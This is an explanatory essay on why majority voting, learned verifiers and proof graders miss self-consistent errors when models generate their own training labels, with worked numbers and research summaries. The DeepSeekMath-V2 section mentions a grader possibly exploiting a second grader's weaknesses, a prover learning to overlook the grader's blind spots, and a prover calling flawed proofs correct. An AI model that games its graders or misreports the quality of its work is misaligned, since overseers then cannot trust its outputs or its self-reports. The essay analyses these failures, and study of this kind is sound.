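Across four models and both datasets, the detector based on the spread of samples scored between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. It can do worse than guessing because these errors, by definition, barely vary across samples, while some correct answers vary more. The trained classifier did best on these errors, but it needs examples with true labels.

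In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models without changing their parameters. Across five benchmarks, reasoning cut the average share of problems that a model got wrong in most samples from 37% to 14%. But the remaining wrong answers were more alike. On MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem from the 8-billion-parameter model matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer wrong labels, but comparing a model's samples is less likely to reveal them.

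### Why more votes don't help

Take 100 invented problems of three kinds:

- On 40, the model gives the right answer in 95% of samples.
- On 40, it gives the right answer in 60% of samples and one wrong answer in the rest.
- On 20, it gives one wrong answer in 95% of samples and the right answer in the rest.

A majority vote produces these numbers of wrong labels, on average:

| Samples per problem | 95% right (40 problems) | 60% right (40 problems) | 95% wrong (20 problems) | Total |
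|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 16 | 19 | 37 |
| 15 | 0 | 8.5 | 20 | 28.5 |
| 101 | 0 | 0.8 | 20 | 20.8 |

More samples remove nearly all the errors on the first 80 problems but none on the last 20, where voting also discards the occasional right answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) states formally that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of the vote approaches the share of problems on which the right answer is the most common one, here 80%.

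A stricter agreement threshold makes the labels less accurate. If the developer takes 101 samples and keeps only answers with at least 80% agreement, the 40 problems in the middle group drop out. That leaves 40 right labels and 20 wrong ones, so the label error rate rises from about 21% to 33%. In the filter formula, the threshold accepts about half of the right labels and all of the self-consistent errors.

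Majority voting can remove most errors when they are independent. Suppose 15 voters each get a random 20% of the problems wrong, independently of one another. A majority would be wrong on at most 0.4% of problems. Each voter is no more accurate than the final vote in the earlier example, but the voters' mistakes fall on different problems.

Voting can do harm on many hard questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Voting made a correct answer less likely on 57% of the problems for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose by 3 to 4 percentage points because voting helped a lot on a few problems.

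The repeated mistakes also seem to depend on the question. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces nearly all of the agreement on wrong answers in five open-weight models by assuming that a model has a fixed probability of giving each answer to a question and draws every sample independently. If so, drawing more samples from the same model only gives a more precise estimate of those probabilities.

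### How much agreement filters remove in practice

Agreement is usually some evidence that an answer is correct, so real filters do better than the one in the example. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) gave GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from financial exams and reports, along with altered versions such as paraphrases and reordered options. A filter that required a consistency score of at least 0.8 kept 89.7% of the answers and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%.

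The filter accepted 92.5% of correct answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, which gives an *a*/*b* of only about 1.5, compared with about 31 for the vote among five separately trained multiplication models. Requiring perfect consistency reduced accepted wrong answers only from 5.2% to 5.1% of all answers.

The filter can be even weaker on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs in which 53 people on a graduate course each drew 50 samples per question. GPT-4.1's majority answers on GPQA-Diamond were wrong 52% of the time overall and 48% of the time when at least 80% of samples agreed. Correct majority answers were therefore about 1.2 times as likely as wrong ones to reach that level of agreement (*a*/*b* ≈ 1.2). Some questions may have faulty answer keys, and some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option letters, so not all of the agreement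 on answers marked wrong reflects a mistaken belief about science.

If the accepted answers become training labels, training reinforces the model's repeated mistakes. This is one way that the collapses seen in training on majority votes can happen.

### What a verifier leaves behind

A learned verifier can catch self-consistent errors that voting misses, but it also accepts some wrong answers. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) defines the *blind-spot rate*, *β*, as the share of a model's wrong answers that the verifier accepts, which is *b* in the filter formula. If a share *q* of all answers is wrong, the verifier accepts *qβ* of all answers in error and detects the remaining *q*(1 − *β*).

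Researchers have studied a loop in which a small *student* model answers questions, a verifier checks the answers, and a stronger *teacher* replaces the rejected ones. The student then trains on the replacements, so it gets direct practice only on mistakes that the verifier detects. Those mistakes become rarer, while the undetected ones remain.

Let *d*ₜ be the share of answers in round *t* that are wrong and detectable, and *u*ₜ the share that are wrong and undetected. Rajput and colleagues model a round as

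*d*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *c*) · *d*ₜ

*u*ₜ₊₁ = *u*ₜ − *γ*(*d*ₜ − *d*ₜ₊₁) + *αu*ₜ

Training corrects a share *c* of the detectable errors. Some of this learning may carry over to undetected errors, and *γ* measures how much. If the student also trains on its own accepted answers, the wrong ones reinforce the undetected errors at a rate *α*.

Suppose 20% of answers are wrong at first, *β* is 30%, and each round corrects half of the detectable errors. With *γ* and *α* both zero:

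| Round | Detectable errors | Undetected errors | All errors | Blind-spot rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | 7% | 6% | 13% | 46% |
| 2 | 3.5% | 6% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 6% | 7.8% | 77% |
| 4 | 0.9% | 6% | 6.9% | 87% |

The student does improve, and the verifier finds fewer mistakes each round. But the same 6% of answers are wrong and accepted in every round, and the verifier now misses most of the remaining errors. If *γ* is 0.2, undetected errors fall towards 3.2%. If *γ* is zero and *α* is 0.1, they grow to 8.8% by round 4.

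Most loops that label their own problems train on accepted answers, so *α* matters for them. The equations also assume that the mix of questions stays the same, but when the problems get harder, each new level can introduce new undetected errors.

### Testing the selection argument

Rajput and colleagues measured the blind-spot rate, *β*, using questions whose answers they knew but the verifier didn't. On GSM8K, with GPT-4o mini as the verifier, *β* rose from 12% for a 0.5-billion-parameter student to 55% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The larger student made fewer mistakes, but the verifier missed more of them. Based on the paper's approximate error counts, it missed over 35 in 300 questions, compared with roughly 20 for the smaller student. The researchers think stronger students make subtler mistakes. Strict answer matching could also have marked some correct answers as wrong, which would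 inflate *β* most for strong students because they make few real errors.

A better verifier reduced the blind spot on hard MATH problems, where *β* was 42% with GPT-4o mini and about 5% with GPT-4.1. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers although only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected about 15% of the correct ones. In a labelling loop, those rejections could reduce coverage.

The training runs did not test the table above, because the students got worse. In one run with a 7-billion-parameter student, the verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3% while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. A verifier's own statistics can therefore miss serious errors, but the student never improved enough to show whether undetected errors would survive.

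One simulation had ten possible answers and a verifier that accepted everything in one fixed region. Accepted errors fell from 33% to 25% over eight rounds when the student trained only on corrections, and to 30% when it also trained on its accepted answers. With a perfect verifier, they fell to zero. Some lasting error was almost guaranteed because the simulation included the verifier's blind region by design. The fall from 33% to 25% is more informative because it means that training on detected errors also corrected some undetected ones. The simulation doesn't show how large this effect would be in a language model.

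### Whether a second model helps

Two verifiers that each miss 30% of a model's errors would together miss 9% if their misses were independent. If both missed the same errors, the second would catch no additional errors.

Different language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different developers.

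More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ*, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

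*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Those three models are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and even an unlimited number with the same correlation would be equivalent to only 1.8. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, with a correlation of 0.21, are equivalent to 3.5. The formula describes the precision of the judges' average, so it doesn't predict the accuracy of their vote.

Some of the measured overlap may come from faulty answer keys. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This inflates the overlap most for accurate models, because they make few real errors. But errors also overlap in forecasting, which has no conventional answer key. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human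 forecasters.

When models' errors overlap, a vote among many models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

Tan and colleagues' results look more encouraging. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the 60% that Kim and colleagues found, because they counted only questions that both models got wrong, whereas Tan and colleagues also included those that the second, larger model got right. Tan and colleagues also used open questions, which have far more possible wrong answers than the multiple-choice questions Kim and colleagues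 used.

Tan and colleagues used this difference to build a *cross-model probe*. They fed the first model's answer to a second model, trained a small classifier on the second model's internal activations, and combined its score with that of a similar classifier for the first model. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, this raised the detection score for self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With classifiers trained on the other dataset, the score rose from 0.73 to 0.83. In a separate test, even a 3-billion-parameter second model helped, though a larger one from a different series helped more.

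The probe can therefore catch errors that sampling can't, but it still ranks some wrong answers above right ones. It also learns from true labels, so its success isn't evidence that two models can correct each other without such labels.

Choosing models of different strengths may help too. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of frontier models and smaller open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five smaller models to six frontier ones raised the vote's accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5% on one dataset and from 67.3% to 71.3% on another. But on the first dataset, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better on their own, at 93.3%.

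### Information from outside the models

To expose an error that every available model shares, a developer needs a result that doesn't depend on the models' answers. Running a program can provide one, as in *Absolute Zero*, and so can an experiment when the question is about the physical world. For example, a laboratory can measure a compound's melting point even if every model gives the same wrong value.

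Measurements can be faulty, though, and many questions are hard to test. For those questions, a developer can pay people for correct answers to a small part of the data.

### Bounding the hidden errors with an audit

Suppose there are 10,000 problems in the same proportions as the 100 above. The 80% agreement threshold keeps about 6,000 labels, of which 2,000 are wrong despite strong agreement. The developer pays experts to answer a random 100 of the 6,000 problems. If 33 of the labels are wrong, a standard 95% confidence interval puts the error rate among all 6,000 between about 25% and 43%. An audit of the labels before the threshold is applied would probably find about 21% wrong, which suggests that the threshold raises the error rate.

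A developer who checks a random sample of 300 labels and finds no errors can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of all the labels are wrong. If 1% were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Checking 300 labels gives nearly the same bound for a set of a million as for a set of 10,000.

The developer has to draw the sample at random from the labels the filter accepted. Checking only answers on which the model disagrees with itself would miss the errors it makes consistently. The developer also needs a new sample each round, preferably from the newest difficulty level, because thousands of correct labels for easy problems can hide a high error rate on the hard ones.

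An audit is much better at measuring errors than at repairing them. In the first example, correcting the 33 wrong labels leaves nearly 2,000 others uncorrected. In Rajput and colleagues' simulation, adding true labels for a random 40% of answers lowered the final error rate only from 25% to 22%. An audit is still useful if it leads the developer to change the filter or stop the loop.

The experts' own errors limit what an audit can establish. If they get 5% of the problems wrong, they can't confirm that the label error rate is 1%. At difficulty levels where nobody can answer reliably, true labels may not be available.

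The average error rate can also be low even when every label on one type of problem is wrong. If that type makes up one label in 1,000, a random sample of 300 labels has only a 26% chance of including any of them. Finding such a weakness takes a deliberate search, like the one that exposed KataGo's trouble with rings of stones.

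## A grader trained alongside the model whose proofs it marks

Mathematicians write most proofs in ordinary language, where Lean can't check the steps and there is often no final answer to compare. DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, writes such proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe training it with a *grader*, a learned verifier that reads a proof and gives it a mark.

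The prover practises on the same 17,503 competition problems in every round, but its proofs become harder to grade. As the prover improves, its remaining mistakes are harder to spot, so the researchers have to retrain the grader to keep up.

### Two graders

The grader gives 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound proof with minor errors or gaps, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error. To create its training data, mathematical experts marked a random sample of proofs written by an earlier DeepSeek model. The grader lists the faults it finds and then gives a mark. If its mark is *s*′ and the expert's is *s*, its reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|.

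This reward doesn't depend on the list of faults. A grader can give a flawed proof the correct mark of 0, justify it with a fault that doesn't exist, and still earn the full reward. Experts therefore marked some of the grader's written analyses too, and the researchers trained a second grader on those marks. It judges whether the reported faults are real and whether they justify the mark. The researchers multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's score.

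The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the marks were as accurate as before. But the second grader measured this improvement, and the first grader had trained to score well with the second, so some of the gain could come from exploiting the second grader's weaknesses.

### A reward for admitting mistakes

When the researchers asked a prover to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the grader easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded accurate self-assessment as well as good proofs:

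reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*

Here *s* is the grader's mark for the proof, *s*′ is the mark the prover gives itself, and *m* is the second grader's mark for the written self-assessment. If *m* is 1, the rewards are:

| Grader's mark | Prover claims 1 | Prover claims 0.5 | Prover claims 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

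A prover that fails earns 0.24 for reporting the failure and nothing for reporting success. Giving up still earns much less than succeeding, because a proof that gets full marks earns at least 0.76.

The formula treats the grader's mark as correct. If the grader gives 1 to a proof with a fatal error, the prover earns 1.00 for also scoring the proof 1 and only 0.76 for correctly scoring it 0. Training then teaches the prover to overlook the same errors as the grader. The two probably share some blind spots from the start, because each round's prover begins with the grader's parameters.

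### Labels for proofs that are hard to grade

Experts need more time to mark a proof when its errors are subtle. To help them, Shao and colleagues first showed them several of the grader's analyses, so that they could check reported faults instead of searching for faults themselves. The researchers then automated this check:

1. The grader analyses each proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the second grader checks it several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
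3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest mark are valid, that mark becomes the proof's label.
4. If no analysis reports a valid fault, the label is 1.
5. The researchers discard any other proof or send it to experts.

Suppose the grader makes 64 independent analyses of a proof, each giving a mark of 0 or 1, and *k* is 2. The proof has a real fault, which the grader spots in 10% of its analyses and the second grader always confirms. The proof then gets the correct label of 0 99% of the time and a label of 1 only 0.1% of the time.

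Another proof is sound, but the grader reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its analyses. If the second grader wrongly confirms 10% of these reports, the proof gets the correct label 73% of the time and a wrong one 4% of the time. In the remaining 23% of cases, it goes to an expert or is thrown away. Without the second grader, at least two analyses would report a nonexistent fault 84% of the time, so extra grading would mostly produce false alarms.

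Repeated grading therefore catches faults that the grader spots occasionally but not those it never spots, just as more votes don't expose a self-consistent error. A proof with such an unseen fault gets a label of 1, and the next grader learns to accept others like it.

In the last two rounds, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgements, but they don't give an agreement rate. Human judgement still influenced those rounds indirectly, through the marking criteria and the expert marks that had trained both graders.

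### Competition results

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs and graded each one 64 times. It then rewrote the best proofs to address the reported faults, for up to 16 cycles or until a proof passed all 64 gradings. DeepSeek's experts marked the highest-scoring proof for each problem:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
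| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The model scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, and the best human contestant scored 90. Its proofs for the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 gradings. For the other problems, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proof. People made the final judgement, so this is good evidence that the grader works on competition problems.

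Some of the paper's other results depend on the grader alone. On 91 problems from DeepSeek's own collection, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects, but DeepSeek's grader marked the proofs. A prover trained to satisfy that grader has an advantage over models that weren't.

IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 problems from Google DeepMind, allows a rough outside check. DeepSeek's experts gave the model 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a language model regraded the advanced half 64 times. The mean score was 73.8%, about 12 points above the experts' figure, while a stricter rule for combining the gradings gave 57.7%. The check isn't fully independent, because the grading model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, also comes from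 DeepSeek.

### Other graders in 2026

The Nemotron model answers proof problems using DeepSeek's cycle of writing, grading and rewriting. It starts with 128 proofs and runs for up to eight rounds. *QED-Nano* (2026), which describes a small model for writing proofs, compares five sets of grading instructions. The strict set includes a marking scheme for each problem, so the grader doesn't have to judge a proof from the problem statement alone.

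Model graders are often too generous. *QEDBENCH* (2026) found that they gave university-level proofs higher marks than human experts did. Favouritism towards proofs from the same model family explained little of this inflation. The largest such effect was 0.033, for Gemini. Choosing a grader from a different developer would therefore not be enough to remove the inflation.

*ProofVerifier* (2026) describes a way to keep people involved without having them check every proof. Language models label batches of proofs, people check a sample from each batch, and the researchers accept or reject the whole batch based on how often the people agree with the models' labels. They accepted one batch with 92% agreement and rejected another with 87%. But the 92% came from only 25 proofs, a sample small enough to be compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from about 74% to 99%.

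### The gap between answering and checking

A model can improve by grading its own work only if its grading provides information that its answers don't already reflect. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure this as the *generation-verification gap*:

gap = accuracy after filtering by the checker − accuracy before filtering

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time, and its own check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 45% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 54 correct ones and 18 wrong ones. This means 75% of the accepted answers are correct, so the gap is 15 percentage points. The *relative gap* is this gap divided by the 40 points the model could have gained, or 37.5%.

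Song and colleagues had models from several families answer each question 128 times and check every answer once. For the smallest models, the gap on school and competition mathematics was zero or negative with nearly every method of checking. For larger models, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in their original training, if they reasoned before scoring an answer. The absolute gap showed no such trend, partly because stronger models have fewer errors to remove.

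The researchers also varied the two roles separately and found that a stronger checker increased the gap, while a stronger answerer reduced it because its errors were harder to detect. DeepSeek faced this problem when its prover improved.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point at every model size, even though the largest model answered 41% correctly, because a model that doesn't know a fact can't check it either. More surprisingly, most models gained nothing from filtering on small sudoku puzzles, even though checking a solution is easier than finding one and only means looking for repeated numbers. Filtering raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 9% to 26%, but a 7-billion-parameter version stayed at 2%.

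Song and colleagues then trained Qwen1.5 models on the accepted answers and repeated the process. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. Once a model has learned to produce answers its checker accepts, the same check filters out little. The models' answers also became less varied. The models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but fewer when allowed many, possibly because the checker rejected rare correct answers.

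Using several different checks can delay this. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, three methods had gaps of 2.1 to 2.5 points when used individually, and accepting only answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points. DeepSeek retrains the grader on new proofs, which could restore the gap if the new labels are accurate.

### A formula for the plateau

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe how fast progress slows. They track *uncertainty*, which is low when a model gives its answers a high probability. Let *S* be the uncertainty of a typical answer, *V* the uncertainty of the answer selected by the model's own check, and *G* = *S* − *V*. They assume that both fall at rates driven by the gap:

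d*S*/d*t* = −*αk*(*G* − *G*∞)

d*V*/d*t* = −*βk*(*G* − *G*∞)

Here *t* is training time, *G*∞ is the gap at which progress stops, and *α*, *β* and *k* are constants, with *α* larger than *β*. The solution is an exponential approach to a plateau:

*S*(*t*) = *S*∞ + (*S*₀ − *S*∞) × e^(−*k*(*α* − *β*)*t*)

*S*∞ = *S*₀ − *α*/(*α* − *β*) × (*G*₀ − *G*∞)

Suppose *S* starts at 60 and *V* at 40, and progress stops when the gap is zero. If the selected answers never improve (*β* = 0), *S* falls to 40. If they improve half as fast as typical answers (*β* = *α*/2), *S* and *V* both end at 20. Improving the check during training doubles the total gain in this example.

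The researchers fitted exponential curves to uncertainty over ten passes of self-training with Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, on two mathematics datasets with two methods of checking. The curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Accuracy on the training problems rose from 30% to 45% for MATH and from 73% to 89% for GSM8K.

A good fit is weak evidence that the gap causes the improvement, since many processes that slow down look roughly exponential. Uncertainty can fall without a gain in accuracy, for example when a model becomes more confident in its mistakes. Uncertainty and accuracy were closely linked in most of the tests, but not for Phi-3.5-mini on MATH.

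The formula also implies, implausibly, that a worse starting model can finish ahead of a better one with an equally good check. If *S* starts at 80 instead of 60 in the second example and nothing else changes, the initial gap doubles and *S* ends at 0 instead of 20. The equations may be useful for predicting when a training run will level off, but they shouldn't be used to compare models.

### How many mistakes a grader can make

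The threshold that Feng and colleagues proved, described in the first section, also limits how many mistakes a grader can make. The share *b* of wrong answers that it accepts must stay below *a*(1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is the raw error rate and *a* is the share of correct answers that it accepts. For a grader that accepts 90% of correct proofs, this gives:

| Correct proofs before grading | Most wrong proofs the grader can accept |
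|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 22.5% |
| 5% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 0.9% |

A very lenient grader is good enough when half the proofs are correct, but when the prover succeeds only 1% of the time, the grader has to reject more than 99% of the wrong proofs. So the demands on the grader increase quickly as problems get harder, and errors also become more difficult to spot.

The theorem assumes that the grader's decisions on different examples are independent. Feng and colleagues also tested imperfect selection on their eigenvalue network, whose answers were right 20.2% of the time. They built a checker that accepted every correct answer and a chosen share *b* of the wrong ones, then trained new networks on the accepted answers.

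With no checking, a new network did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect checker, accuracy nearly doubled. The new network overtook the original when 1/(1 + *b*) was about 0.65, so *b* was about 0.54. At that point only about 32% of the accepted labels were correct.

The theorem would have required *b* to be below about 0.25. Feng and colleagues describe 0.65 as close to the original network's error rate, but that rate was 80%. The experiment probably had a looser requirement than the theorem because beating the original network is easier than becoming perfect, and because a predicted eigenvalue can take many wrong values, whereas each example in the theorem's two-answer task has only one wrong answer.

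More data doesn't always make up for a weak checker. In one simulation, training on about 10,000 examples accepted by a weak checker gave better results than training on more.

### What no automatic check can guarantee

A better grader can make fewer mistakes, but for some kinds of improvement, no automatic check can eliminate them. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider a program that proposes replacements for itself and a *gate* that accepts or rejects each one. They prove that if programs can run for any length of time, no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else.

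The proof uses a simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the current program outputs 0, and the proposed replacement works like this:

1. It runs the gate on itself.
2. If the gate accepts it, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects it, it outputs 1.

The gate is wrong either way, because the replacement is no better if the gate accepts it and a real improvement if the gate rejects it. A standard theorem in computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. The result also holds for gates that make random choices and are right at least two thirds of the time on every proposal. It still holds if the gate only has to find one improvement in a list that contains some.

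A time limit removes the contradiction. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it outputs 1 within 1,000 steps, and the gate tests each proposal by running it for up to 1,000 steps. The troublesome program has to run the whole gate before it can answer, which takes more than 1,000 steps, so it runs out of time and scores 0. The gate therefore correctly rejects it. If the number of proposals is limited, the gate can test them all and find an improvement by this score if one exists.

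Moser and colleagues present this as a worst-case result. It doesn't rule out self-improvement or limit the checking of finished formal proofs, which Lean can do. A gate that accepted only replacements with a formal proof of improvement would never accept a false improvement, but it would miss infinitely many real ones. The theorem doesn't apply to gates that consult people, because a person isn't a program of this kind.

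Time limits create a different problem, because the score under a limit can rise while real performance falls. Moser and colleagues give an example, shown here with ten tasks. The first program solves all ten correctly but too slowly, so it scores 0. Each update makes the program fast enough on one task but makes it fail another it used to solve slowly. The gate accepts every update because the measured score rises by one. After five updates the score is 5, but the program solves only five tasks, down from ten. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss.
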